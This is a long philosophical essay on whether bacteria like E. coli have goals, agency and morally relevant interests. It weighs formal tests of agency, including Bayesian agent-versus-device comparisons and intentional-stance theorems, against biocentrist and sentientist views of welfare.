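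Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure doesn't resolve this. Suppose a virus infects half the cells in a population, and only 5% of infected cells would survive if left alone. A detector triggers suicide in all infected cells and no healthy ones, so half the population survives. If someone scrambles the match between detector and virus, the detector goes off in half the cells whether or not they are infected, and survival drops to about 26%. The detector's information is therefore valuable, because it stops healthy cells from killing themselves. But 52.5% would survive without any suicide machinery, so a cell can have useful information and still use it in a system that lowers its chance of survival.

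Saborido, Mossio and Moreno responded to the problem of reproduction in 2011 by proposing that a self-maintaining system can extend over generations, so that a parent's reproductive organs help to maintain an organisation that includes its offspring. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez objected in 2016 that this turns the theory into another version of the historical one. Explaining cell suicide would require a further extension, since the dying cell leaves no offspring and the beneficiaries are its neighbours. The goal would then belong to a lineage or a colony, and it would be odd to call it the cell's own.

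In other biological cases, too, the unit that maintains itself is different from the unit that selection favours. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* describes microbes that contribute to their host's physiology without gaining any reproductive advantage from doing so. These microbes and their host may be part of one working body, but they have separate evolutionary interests.

It seems better to accept that replication and self-maintenance can supply different goals, rather than broadening one to cover both. A healthy *E. coli* in sugary water can serve both goals by feeding, but an infected one cannot, so anyone who wanted to help it achieve its goal would have to decide which goal to count.

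### The dispute over biological agency

In 2022 Sultan, the biologist Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued that biologists need the idea of agency. According to Quanta Magazine, they thought it could fill gaps in gene-centred explanations of how organisms acquire, inherit and evolve traits. They defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to its conditions. On their view, a goal is a state that a system reliably reaches or keeps through adaptive responses.

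DiFrisco and Richard Gawne answered with a dilemma in *Biological agency* (2025). An organism's tendency to reach useful outcomes may be an adaptation, in which case natural selection explains why it exists and feedback mechanisms explain how it works. Or the organism may represent a goal in its mind, as people do when they take up a sport, but then only creatures with complex nervous systems can have goals. They see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that "agency" would explain.

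DiFrisco and Gawne use the example of *Antechinus*, a small Australian marsupial, to argue that whether a behaviour is adaptive is a question about selection. Males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and bleeding in the gut, and die soon after the breeding season. Males that experimenters kept apart from females lived longer. The frantic mating looks self-destructive to a human observer, but DiFrisco and Gawne say the only workable way to decide whether it is adaptive is to see whether males that mate this way leave more offspring.

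DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that anyone can test whether the whole organism regulates its parts, as Sultan and colleagues say it does. An experimenter can disturb a protein, a membrane or a temperature, but can't disturb the whole cell while leaving every part alone. When *E. coli* switches from glucose to lactose, for instance, two regulatory proteins respond to the levels of the sugars and control the genes for digesting lactose. Some purely chemical mixtures also switch between stable patterns, so although one could call the bacterium's switch a decision, DiFrisco and Gawne see no way to grant agency to the bacterium and deny it to the mixtures.

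Sultan replied in Quanta Magazine that critics had misunderstood the proposal, and that it involves only physical processes. This answers the suspicion that agency is a mysterious extra force. She considers it a testable hypothesis that agency exists throughout life, but she doesn't say in her reply what experiment would count against it.

The fullest reply is the science writer Philip Ball's *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error because they treat agency as a rival explanation rather than a phenomenon to explain. Photosynthesis consists of molecular steps, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis doesn't exist. Ball also argues that natural selection doesn't replace goals, since "evolution introduces goals". Hunger is an adaptation, but biologists still have to find out how it arises and how animals respond to it. Adaptation alone predicts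 very little about how a fox will chase a hare, because anything the fox does could be called adaptive.

Ball is right that explaining where something came from does not show that it isn't real. His view also accounts for the accidental cell, because if selection produces goals as it produces eyes, an accidental duplicate could have goals just as an accidental eye could see. But his example of a virus pursuing a bacterium, which he says has a goal no less than a fox pursuing a hare, works against him. He mentions feedback between sensing and movement, but viruses that infect bacteria cannot swim. They drift until they bump into a cell, so the observer is reading pursuit into their movement, which is the mistake that DiFrisco and Gawne warn about. A white blood cell crawling after a bacterium would have been a better example, because it senses its target and changes direction.

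*Mind Everywhere*, which defends wider talk about goals, argues that molecular explanations are not enough. If they were, there would be no reason not to reduce further, to the smallest scale of physics, and nobody expects that to help in designing medicines. This is a fair argument for describing cells at several levels, but it gives no reason to think that the useful higher-level description has to mention goals.

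### Fulda's two-stage proposal

According to Fulda, a naturalistic account of agency must identify which physical systems have it and show that goals explain something that causes alone do not. Fulda thinks both sides expect one theory to do both. Closure does the first, and for the second Fulda uses Walsh's ecological account, in which a goal is a state that an organism tends to reach by choosing among its possible responses according to what its surroundings offer. The bacterium runs and tumbles as it does because glucose is food for it and this pattern leads it to glucose. If the goal or the surroundings had been different, it would have responded differently.

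Fulda compares agency to viscosity. Engineers can describe how honey and water flow without mentioning their very different molecules. Similarly, biologists can identify goal-directed behaviour before asking how cells produce it. On this view, closure explains how agency works in living things but doesn't define agency.

Fulda claims that if one pathway had failed, the bacterium would have used another response from its repertoire. That is sometimes true, as when *E. coli* switches to a different food, but mutants without the protein CheZ just keep tumbling. Fulda also concedes that the ecological account defines goals, responses and opportunities in terms of one another and draws no strict line around the systems to which these concepts apply. Borderline cases matter more when deciding whether a bacterium's goals deserve weight than they do for engineers working with viscosity, which also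 has no strict boundary.

### Where to draw the line

Stankozi, in *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency*, observes that theorists who start from humans tend to set very demanding criteria for agency, while those who start from life in general attribute it very freely. She recommends moving between the two approaches.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, distinguish four properties that other authors often conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, and goal-directed if it tends to maintain the organisation that keeps it viable. It is an agent only if it also changes how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. It is open-ended if it can also transform the range of things it can do. They note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but the norms that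 govern their stability have different origins.

By these definitions, a cell could have a goal without being an agent. *E. coli* is a plausible agent if its inherited preparations count as anticipation. Its chemotaxis is a weaker case because the circuit responds only to the last few seconds. Running for longer when conditions improve could be called a prediction that they will keep improving, but that prediction is built into the circuit.

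Bourrat and Barron offer a simpler test: whether an entity would maintain itself and reproduce if it were moved elsewhere in its normal environment. A free-living bacterium passes, as does a honeybee colony, which keeps going when beekeepers move its hive. A human gene fails because nothing copies or repairs it unless it is in the right position among other DNA. A liver also fails unless a surgeon reconnects it.

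Whether something passes the test depends on its environment. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that enzymes copy into new places in the genome. Some carry the instructions for making those enzymes, and Bourrat and Barron count these as passing within the cell. Others lack the instructions but pass when the enzymes are already present. By the same reasoning, Spiegelman's RNA seems to pass the copying half of the test, since the enzyme that copied it was present throughout the tube. The RNA doesn't repair itself, so whether it passes the whole test depends on how much self-maintenance is required.

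Something that passes the test is only a candidate for having goals. Bourrat and Barron decline to say which candidates have them, because they would first have to settle what it takes to represent a goal and whether a bacterium can do it.

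## Goals as the best description of a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that whether something has goals depends on how well people can predict its behavior by assuming that it does. On his view, they can settle the question without first finding a representation inside it.

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means working from its materials and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming it will work as its maker intended, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. Taking the intentional stance means working out which beliefs and desires the thing ought to have in its situation, then expecting it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. A chess player can't calculate a program's next move from the currents in its chips, but she can often guess it by assuming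 the program wants to win.

Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way across many situations. He knew that this definition could seem to include too much. One could say, for example, that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But we can already predict that the lectern will stay where it is, so attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't improve the prediction.

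Dennett also denied that goals exist only in the observer's mind, as they would if Okasha's suspicion about projection were right. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. They would still miss that many physically different movements would have placed the same order for shares, which is a fact about the broker whether or not a Martian ever notices it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) concludes more cautiously from Dennett's criterion that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

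*E. coli* is a borderline case. Assuming it wants sugar is a quick way to predict where a population will gather. But biologists can predict this in more detail from the receptors and motors, and the assumption fails for Adler's mutants, which crowded around a sugar they couldn't use. Dennett never said exactly how much the intentional stance has to add. Several researchers have tried to make his idea exact, although *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as unfinished.

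### A tendency toward a small target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by where it tends to go, without referring to beliefs or desires. Such a system moves toward a small set of target states from any state in a much wider set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint applies the definition to the whole system, such as a marble and the bowl it rolls in, rather than to the marble alone.

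A ball in a valley qualifies, but only weakly. It still reaches the bottom if someone moves it or changes its speed, but not if someone turns it into a cube or puts a barrier in its way. A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint counts the system with the robot as a stronger case because it withstands more kinds of disturbance.

Flint's example of a tree is closer to a bacterium. He imagines a sealed region 100 metres on each side, containing soil, air and one tree. Very few of the possible arrangements of those atoms include a full-grown tree, and most are just a thin haze. Yet the region moves toward those few arrangements from a seed or a sapling, and even after someone cuts off a branch. Flint argues that the tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. DNA can't build anything without the rest of the cell,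 and natural selection explains how the tree came to exist but isn't something inside the region that makes it grow.

Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would absurdly make a bottle cap an optimiser, because it keeps water in an unlikely place. Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set, and because a molecule placed outside doesn't go back in. The definition also excludes a satellite, which follows a new orbit after a push.

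*E. coli* in a sugar gradient passes this test, and so do the marble, the thermostat and a candle flame that recovers from a draught. Flint suggests that something closer to agency may appear when a tiny change can give a system a new target. Turning a dial does this for the thermostat, and changing one receptor gene might do it for a bacterium, but no comparably small change does it for the marble. A tree is harder to retarget than a thermostat, because someone would have to alter the DNA in all its cells, so ease of retargeting is probably a poor guide to which things matter.

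Another difficulty is that entropy tends to rise in a sealed box. Flint concedes that his tree would eventually decay into gas, and suggests either assuming an outside power source or considering only what happens up to some time T.

That deals with decay but not growth. Suppose someone seals soil, air and fungal spores in a box, and mushrooms grow. Growth releases heat, which can spread through the box in an enormous number of ways, so the box has more possible microscopic arrangements with mushrooms than with spores. The target set is then larger than the starting set, but the definition requires it to be smaller.

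Flint could allow heat to leave the system, so that the remaining atoms settle into fewer arrangements, but then freezing water would also qualify as an optimising system. Or he could ignore heat and count only coarse states such as "bare soil" and "grown mushroom", but then a metal bar that is hot at one end would qualify, because it reaches an even temperature from many uneven ones. Flint uses fine-grained states when he excludes the universe as a whole, because he argues that nearly all its possible states are close to maximum disorder. Whether something is an optimising system therefore depends partly on how someone chooses to divide up its states.

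### Device or agent

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, stay closer to Dennett and compare two kinds of description by how well they predict. A device description gives a system's response to each input. An agent description gives a goal and works out what a system pursuing it would do, with some allowance for mistakes. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

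P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could respond only to what was in front of them and to their own last move, while each agent was heading for a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description won by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description won by over 900 to one, and it also won when the triangle took 66 steps to make a trip that needed only 36. When the triangle followed the walls, a rule for turning whenever a wall is in front predicted its path far better than the agent description did, although an onlooker might say the triangle wanted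 to avoid the walls.

The same method works for an imaginary bacterium that makes 100 moves, 70 of them up a gradient. One hypothesis is that it seeks food and gets the direction right 70% of the time. Another is that it moves blindly, with equal chances of going up or down. The observed moves favour the food-seeker by

(0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰) / 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3,700 to 1.

This is a little unfair because someone chose 0.7 after seeing the moves. If we treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, the ratio falls to about 430 to 1, which is still strong evidence against blind movement.

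Another alternative to blind movement is a mechanical rule under which the cell tumbles less while the concentration is rising, which makes 70% of its moves go up. This rule gives the observed moves exactly the same probability as the food-seeking hypothesis does, so the ratio between the two is 1, and a million more moves of the same kind wouldn't change that. The observer therefore has no reason to favor either hypothesis more than they did before looking.

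Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the observer's prior beliefs. One way to set these is to assign a weight of 2^−ℓ to a description that takes ℓ bits to write. If the description in terms of a goal is three bits shorter than the one in terms of a rule, it starts with an advantage of 8 to 1. However, the lengths depend on the language. "Find sugar" is short in a language that has a word for sugar, and long in one that has words only for receptors and voltages. Orseau and colleagues regard the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

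A better test is to look for cases where the two descriptions make different predictions. Adler's mutants are one such case, since only the mechanical rule predicts that they would gather around a sugar they can't use. A defender of goals can reply that the cell seeks the chemical rather than food, which makes the two descriptions agree again, but each revision like this brings the goal closer to a restatement of the mechanism.

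### Reading beliefs into a machine

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, replace the contest between predictions with a test of consistency. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which someone has to act without seeing the full situation. The best strategy is to keep a probability for each possible situation, update it by Bayes' rule as signals arrive, and choose the action that gives the highest expected reward. Biehl and Virgo ask whether a machine's physical states could stand for such probabilities. There are two conditions:

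1. If a state m stands for some belief, then the state that follows an input must stand for that belief after a correct Bayesian update on the input.
2. In every state, the machine does what is best given the belief that the state stands for.

A very simple machine can meet these conditions. Suppose a swimming cell contains a counter that goes up by one when the cell senses a rise in sugar and down by one when it senses a fall. Suppose also that a rise is twice as likely when the cell is heading up the gradient as when it is heading down, and that the reverse is true of a fall. Each rise then doubles the odds that the cell is heading up and each fall halves them, so a counter at n can represent odds of 2ⁿ to 1. Finally, suppose the cell tumbles whenever the counter drops below zero, and the counter then resets to zero because the new direction is random. The cell then acts as someone with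 those beliefs would if tumbling were worthwhile whenever the cell was more likely to be heading down.

The same counter can also stand for odds of 3ⁿ to 1, if the signals are assumed to be more reliable. Nothing about the machine makes one reading better than the other. Biehl and Virgo also require only that the beliefs be consistent, not that they be true, so the world described by those beliefs can be quite unlike the real one. The rewards exist only in the interpretation. So this test can show that we can coherently treat a system as having beliefs and a goal, but not that the system has that goal rather than another.

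### Every behaviour maximises something

It is easy to find an objective function for any system at all. Suppose that a system always does the same thing after the same history h of inputs and outputs, and call that action π(h). Now score each action a by

u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

The system gets the highest possible score at every step because u gives that score to whatever the system does. The marble and a corpse both maximise functions of this kind. If a system behaves partly at random, one can use a function that gives every outcome the same score, since no behaviour could then score higher. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one could even credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

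McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a more careful version. They treat a system as trying to make some success happen at least once, in an environment that it "believes" it is in. For every deterministic behaviour, there is a combination of goal and environment for which that behaviour is the only best one. For instance, the system might "believe" that a single departure from what it actually does would end all hope of success. Random behaviour can be among the best but never the only best, because if it is optimal to toss a coin between two actions, either action alone must be just as good. (Limits on memory can change this.)

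Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents using Orseau and colleagues' method. The theorem shows that a test cannot do this if it checks only whether a behaviour is optimal for something. It is still possible to compare descriptions by their simplicity, but the distinction then depends entirely on how simplicity is measured.

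Simplicity excludes the function u, which is as long as a complete list of the system's behaviour, but it is less useful for telling goals from mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a system that competently seeks something behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid it but always picks the worst option by its own standards. The second description is hardly longer than the first, so simplicity gives little reason to choose between them.

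A stricter requirement is that an objective should predict what the system will do in conditions nobody has observed. The function u fails this requirement because nobody can write it down for new conditions without already knowing the behaviour. The objective "move toward more attractant" does make such predictions, and they are correct in many gradients that a given cell has never encountered. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't yet determine which of the permitted readings is better, and they suspect that the answer involves limits on what a system can remember or compute.

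None of this rules out attributing a goal to a marble rolling in a bowl, since "go downhill until you can't" is a short description that works in bowls of every shape. Orseau and colleagues point out that a falling stone's supposed wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. That is a good reason to prefer physics for predicting the path, but someone who only wants to know where the marble will end up may do better with the goal.

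### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame, by which they mean a set of prior choices about how to look at it. They start from the conditions for minimal agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed, split into four, and argue that each one requires a choice:

- The system needs a boundary, but one can often draw it in several places. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
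- It must be the source of its actions, but a causal model may or may not contain an agent depending on which variables someone puts into it.
- It needs a goal, and some principle has to exclude the trivial ones.
- It must adapt. A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. By the looser standard *E. coli* adapts each time it delays a tumble.

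*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a similar worry that the results of modelling agents from outside may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

Abel and colleagues are right that these judgements need choices, but they also call the choices arbitrary, which doesn't follow. A bacterium makes its own membrane and uses it to stay alive. Someone could instead draw the boundary around half the cell and a drop of water, but the result wouldn't maintain itself or move as a unit. For this cell, at least, the membrane is plainly the better boundary for almost any purpose. The choice of a goal is much harder to defend this way, because "more attractant", "more food" and "more descendants" each suit a different purpose. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and they have not yet defined frames mathematically.

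If whether a system has a goal depends on the model used to describe it, it is hard to see how moral standing could rest on having one. A bacterium might have a goal in a biologist's model and none in a physicist's, but a technician about to sterilise a dish needs a single answer. If standing did rest on goals, she could change what she owed the bacteria by switching models. A vet who could predict a dog's behaviour entirely from its nerve cells, and no longer needed to talk about what it wants, would still wrong the dog by kicking it.

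It isn't always a problem for a property to depend on a frame of reference. A car's speed depends on what one measures it against, but everyone can agree on its speed relative to the pedestrian it hits, which is the speed that matters. Some duties even depend on convention, such as the duty not to walk across a field that legally belongs to someone else. But we owe that duty to the owner, and it gives the field no moral standing.

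A defender of bacteria could say that a goal counts only if it shows up in every reasonable frame. The dog's goals would probably meet this test, but the bacterium has goals in some reasonable frames and not in others. Or she could appeal to the physical facts that make one frame better than another, as Dennett appealed to the pattern in the broker's behaviour. Those facts don't depend on who is watching, but she would then have to say which of them matter morally, and her argument would no longer rely on how useful a description is.

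### The size of a goal

The biologist Michael Levin prefers to ask how large a system's goals are. In 2019 he proposed comparing very different systems by the furthest events, in space and time, that they can measure and try to affect. He called the region within those limits a cognitive light cone. A bacterium's is tiny, since it responds to nearby sugar over a few seconds. A dog can look for food across a neighbourhood but presumably can't worry about what will happen in another town next month. People can work for results on the other side of the world or after their own deaths.

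Levin also applies the idea to cells within a body. Cells that exchange electrical signals can together pursue a goal far larger than any single cell's, such as building a limb of the right shape. He suggests that in cancer, cells' goals shrink and each cell returns to pursuing its own interests.

Measuring how far a system's goals reach in space and time lets biologists compare a cell, a tissue and an animal without first deciding which of them has a mind. But they have to identify a goal before they can measure it, so any doubt about what the goal is also applies to the measurement. A swimming *E. coli* has a memory of about four seconds, over which it compares concentrations across roughly 80 micrometres of water. If its inherited preparation for maltose also counts, its goals reach hours ahead, and the measurement depends on whether those goals belong to the cell or to its lineage.

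The size of a goal is also not a plausible measure of moral weight. An oil company plans decades ahead on several continents, while a newborn baby's goals hardly extend beyond the next feed, yet few people would conclude that the company matters more for its own sake.

### What a cell could be said to believe

The most detailed attempt to find beliefs in *E. coli* concerns the receptors it uses in chemotaxis. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, imagined a cell that swims up or down a gradient along a line and gets noisy signals about the concentration. They derived the best way to calculate Z, the probability that the cell is heading down, and compared it with a standard model of a, the fraction of the cell's receptors that are active:

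Z = 1 / (1 + e^θ) and a = 1 / (1 + e^f).

θ measures the odds that the cell is heading toward higher concentration, and f is the difference in energy between the active and inactive forms of a receptor. Both rise with the logarithm of the concentration, and a slow correction adjusts each of them. In the ideal calculation the correction is a running prediction, and in the cell it is the number of methyl groups on the receptors. Without noise, the two sets of equations have the same form, so one could read receptor activity as the cell's estimate of the chance that it is going the wrong way.

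The ideal calculation also reproduced the measured response of the methylation system after Nakamura and Kobayashi adjusted two numbers. One sets the assumed share of time that the cell is heading down at only 28%. The other implies that cells change direction ten to thirty times less often than measurements of tumbling suggest. This mismatch may arise because laboratory conditions differ from natural ones, because an estimate used in the calculation is wrong, or because evolution has given the cell the right kind of circuit without tuning it well.

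Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021) added a goal in *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis*. Their ideal cell maximizes its progress up the gradient, with later progress counting for less and a penalty for changing its tumbling rate. Its best strategy is to tumble more often as Z rises, much as a real cell does when more of its receptors are active. Adding this goal also explained a lopsided pattern in the methylation measurements that the earlier version had fitted only with an extra adjustment.

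This is a far better case than the lectern's, because the goal helped to explain a measurement. But the researchers chose the goal themselves and then worked out the best strategy for it. They did not rule out other goals, and the theorem of McGregor and colleagues suggests that others would also fit. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), a commentary on the measurements by Mattingly and colleagues, also reports that an ideal cell would drift up the gradient a few times faster than a real one. Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating, so a real cell would presumably fail their test unless they relaxed it.

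These tests can show that *E. coli* does not move blindly, and that "climb toward more attractant" is a compact description that holds up in new conditions and can guide experiments. But a mechanical rule may predict the same movements, so the tests can't show that the cell really wants this, or wants anything. They also leave open whether reaching the sugar is good for the cell, and whether anyone should count its objective when making a decision. An engineer could use the same equations to build a robot that finds gas leaks, and the equations would describe the robot's search just as well.

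## From biological function to interests

An antibiotic is good for a patient because it is bad for the bacteria infecting her. Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, makes a similar point about weed killer, which gardeners value precisely because it is bad for weeds. Remarks like these sound literal, and biocentrists, who believe that every living thing has moral standing, think they are. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

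1. Living things are goal-directed. Their parts and activities serve ends such as survival and reproduction.
2. So things can go well or badly for them, depending on whether they reach those ends.
3. So they have interests, or a good of their own, whether or not they are aware of it.
4. So they have moral standing.

Step 3 adds little to step 2, since an interest in this sense is just something that can go well or badly for a being. Biocentrists need one argument to get from goals to interests and another to get from interests to moral standing. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi defends an argument of the first kind but says that having interests is at best necessary for moral standing.

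### Four versions

Most of this debate starts from Kenneth Goodpaster's 1978 paper on what it takes to matter morally. He thought plants' "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves" made it difficult to deny that plants have interests.

Paul Taylor went further in 1986 and called every organism a "teleological center of life", meaning that everything it does tends to keep it alive and enable it to reproduce and adapt. On this view, a bacterium has a single good because its parts work together. Taylor reserved the word "interests" for beings that can take an interest in something, but said that other organisms still have a good of their own. His account fits a healthy *E. coli* cell in sugary water, but fits less well if the cell carries a plasmid that poisons any daughter cell that doesn't inherit the plasmid.

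In 1998, Gary Varner made the argument more precise by proposing that an organism has a biological interest in whatever would fulfil a selected function of one of its parts. He thought animals have such interests in addition to their desires. A cat may badly want to go outside, for example, even though the fleas and cars there make staying in better for her. But fleas and cars also cause pain, so someone who thinks only feelings matter can explain this case just as easily.

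In Nicholas Agar's 2001 version, anything with states that represent something has intrinsic value, and selected functions determine what those states represent (summarised in McShane 2019, *Against etiological function accounts of interests*). Even organisms without minds then have what Agar calls "biopreferences". The dispute over the magnetic bacterium also arises here, since its biopreference might be for water without oxygen or just for the direction of the magnetic field, and someone who wanted to respect that preference would need to know which.

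### The sentientist denial

Joel Feinberg and Peter Singer denied that anything can be good or bad for a thing that feels nothing. According to Basl, Feinberg thought that statements about what is good for such things are really about what is good for beings that can feel. On this view, acid is bad for a maple because people want maples to flourish. Singer thought that such statements make no sense.

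Weed killer is a problem for Feinberg's translation, since nobody who buys it wants the weeds to flourish. But Basl admits that the way people talk is only a starting point. People also say that a tractor needs oil, and Steve Sapontzis, a defender of animals, replied that oiling the tractor is in the farmer's interest, not the tractor's. Someone who says that weed killer is bad for weeds may only mean that it stops them from growing.

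Biocentrists answer that having an interest is different from taking an interest. A smoker may have an interest in giving up even if he doesn't care about his health. Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, adds that people have an interest in the balance of microbes in their gut, even if they have never thought about it. These examples show that a being can have an interest without being aware of it. But lung disease and a bad gut make a person's life feel worse, so the examples don't show that a being aware of nothing can have interests.

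Bruckner complains that philosophers rarely argue for the sentience requirement and mostly treat it as obvious. Wayne Sumner is an exception. Dussault (2018) sets out his argument in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*. Sumner takes welfare to be how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and distinguishes this from being a good example of one's kind. A woman might develop all her talents and still wish, at the end of her life, that she had spent more time just hanging out. She was an excellent example of a human being, but her life could have gone better for her.

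A bacterium that swims fast and adapts precisely is an excellent bacterium. Sumner thinks that biocentrists have described this kind of excellence and mistaken it for welfare. They would have to explain what makes being excellent good *for the bacterium*, and they can't say that the bacterium likes it.

Sentientists can accept that bacteria have interests. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, states their principle as "All and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration". This is compatible with bacteria having interests that are not worthy of moral consideration.

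### Basl's definition

In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), the philosopher John Basl built what he considered the best version of biocentrism to argue that even this version fails. Dunnington explains in a review of the book that Basl began with theories of welfare. On some theories, a being's welfare depends only on its conscious states. On others, it depends on how those states relate to the world, for instance whether the being gets what it wants. If either kind of theory is correct, a bacterium without a mind has no welfare.

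Basl prefers theories on which some things are good for a being regardless of what it feels or wants. In his paper on machines, he imagines two men whose lives are identical except that one man's wife is unfaithful and he never finds out. The other man plausibly has the better life, but Basl also says that only beings with certain mental capacities can benefit from living an authentic life. The example therefore doesn't show that a being with no mind can benefit from anything.

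Moosavi quotes Basl's definition of what is good for an organism O that feels nothing. It has two parts:

- X is good for O exactly when X promotes one of O's ends, and bad for O exactly when X frustrates one of them.
- E is one of O's ends exactly when, among O's ancestors, "there was selection for E at the level of individual organisms".

*E. coli* cells that swam toward sugar left more descendants than cells that did not, so reaching sugar is one of a cell's goals. A technician who adds sugar to the dish therefore benefits the cell. What is good for the cell is then a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

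The restriction to individual organisms means that an organism does not automatically have all the ends of its parts. The plasmid's toxin spread without helping cells, so killing daughter cells is not one of the bacterium's ends. Suicide after viral infection is harder to classify because it spread by saving the dying cell's relatives, and biologists disagree about whether to describe such cases as selection among individuals, genes or groups.

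### Corkscrews and synthetic cells

A corkscrew has its shape because someone selected that shape for opening bottles. If past selection is enough to give a bacterium goals, it seems the corkscrew should have goals too, and then rust is bad for the corkscrew. Feinberg and Sapontzis thought this conclusion absurd enough to refute the biocentrists' argument. Most biocentrists have looked for a difference between organisms and artefacts. Varner said that only natural selection creates interests, and Taylor said that a machine's goals come from people while an organism's goals are its own.

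Basl and his colleague Ronald Sandler reply with the example of synthetic organisms. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl discusses Arto, an imaginary organism that engineers designed to maintain itself and reproduce. The philosopher Sune Holm invented Arto as an objection to Varner. Suppose Arto is identical to a natural bacterium. On Varner's account, the bacterium has an interest in keeping its membrane working, but Arto does not, because natural selection did not produce it. This is hard to believe, since acid would destroy both in the same way. Basl concludes that design can create ends just as natural selection can.

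Taylor's claim that machines borrow their goals could mean that machines exist only because people have a use for them. But the same is true of many crops, and a drought would still be bad for a field of corn that the farmer had abandoned. The claim could also mean that we can't explain why a machine has its goals without mentioning somebody's intentions. Basl replies that parents may strongly influence their child's choice of career, but a promotion in that career would still benefit the child.

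The argument also applies to collectives. Dunnington reports Basl's view that natural selection sometimes acts on groups of organisms, rarely on species and never on ecosystems. Some groups would then have a welfare, possibly including groups that nobody had thought of protecting, while the ecosystems that many environmentalists care about would have none.

Biocentrists must therefore either deny that organisms without feeling have a welfare or accept a basis for welfare that also covers corkscrews, computers and some groups. Basl accepts the second option, but thinks nobody will want to give corkscrews moral standing. He concludes that a thing can have a welfare without having moral standing, and that this is true of plants and bacteria too.

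Arto is a good objection to Varner, but it doesn't let Basl extend the argument to corkscrews. Arto also maintains itself, and if that is what gives it interests, corkscrews have none, because they don't maintain themselves.

Basl's account also has a drawback that the self-maintenance view avoids. A chance duplicate of *E. coli* would have no ends on his account, because neither nature nor an engineer selected anything about it. Basl accepts this and compares the duplicate to gears that someone throws over his shoulder and that land by chance in the form of a clock, which he thinks are not for telling the time. He adds that a duplicate dog could still suffer, so his account doesn't permit torturing it. But that doesn't make it easier to believe that starvation harms an ordinary bacterium and not its duplicate.

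### Self-maintenance as a source of interests

Holm proposed in 2012 that biological interests come from self-maintenance. A self-maintaining system affects its surroundings in ways that preserve at least some of the conditions it needs to exist. On this view, whatever helps it do this is good for it. *E. coli*, Arto and the accidental duplicate therefore all have interests, but the corkscrew does not.

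Candle flames and hurricanes also help to preserve the conditions they need. According to McShane, Holm accepted that they would have interests too, adding that such interests need not matter morally. Basl considers this a worse result than his own, because a natural hurricane has no purpose. Holm's later paper, *Teleology and biocentrism* (2017), examines whether an organisational account of purposes could help biocentrists with this problem. Requiring organisational closure might exclude the flame, since it can't make a new wick.

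Moosavi objects that these further conditions don't help, using an example from the philosopher Justin Garson. After one panic attack, a person watches her body anxiously for signs of another, which makes another more likely. She also avoids the place where it happened, so she never learns that it is harmless. The disorder and several distinct mechanisms thus sustain each other, but nobody thinks the mechanisms are functioning well when they keep the disorder going. Garson used the example against the organisational theory of functions, but it is just as much a problem for a theory of interests, unless its defenders can explain why a panic disorder isn't the kind of system their theory covers.

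The philosopher S. Hoffmann has also considered basing interests on self-maintenance. Any such account needs a definition of the self that an organism maintains. For most purposes, a bacterium's membrane marks the boundary of its self, but the self is less clear when a cell divides or when microbes and their host depend on each other.

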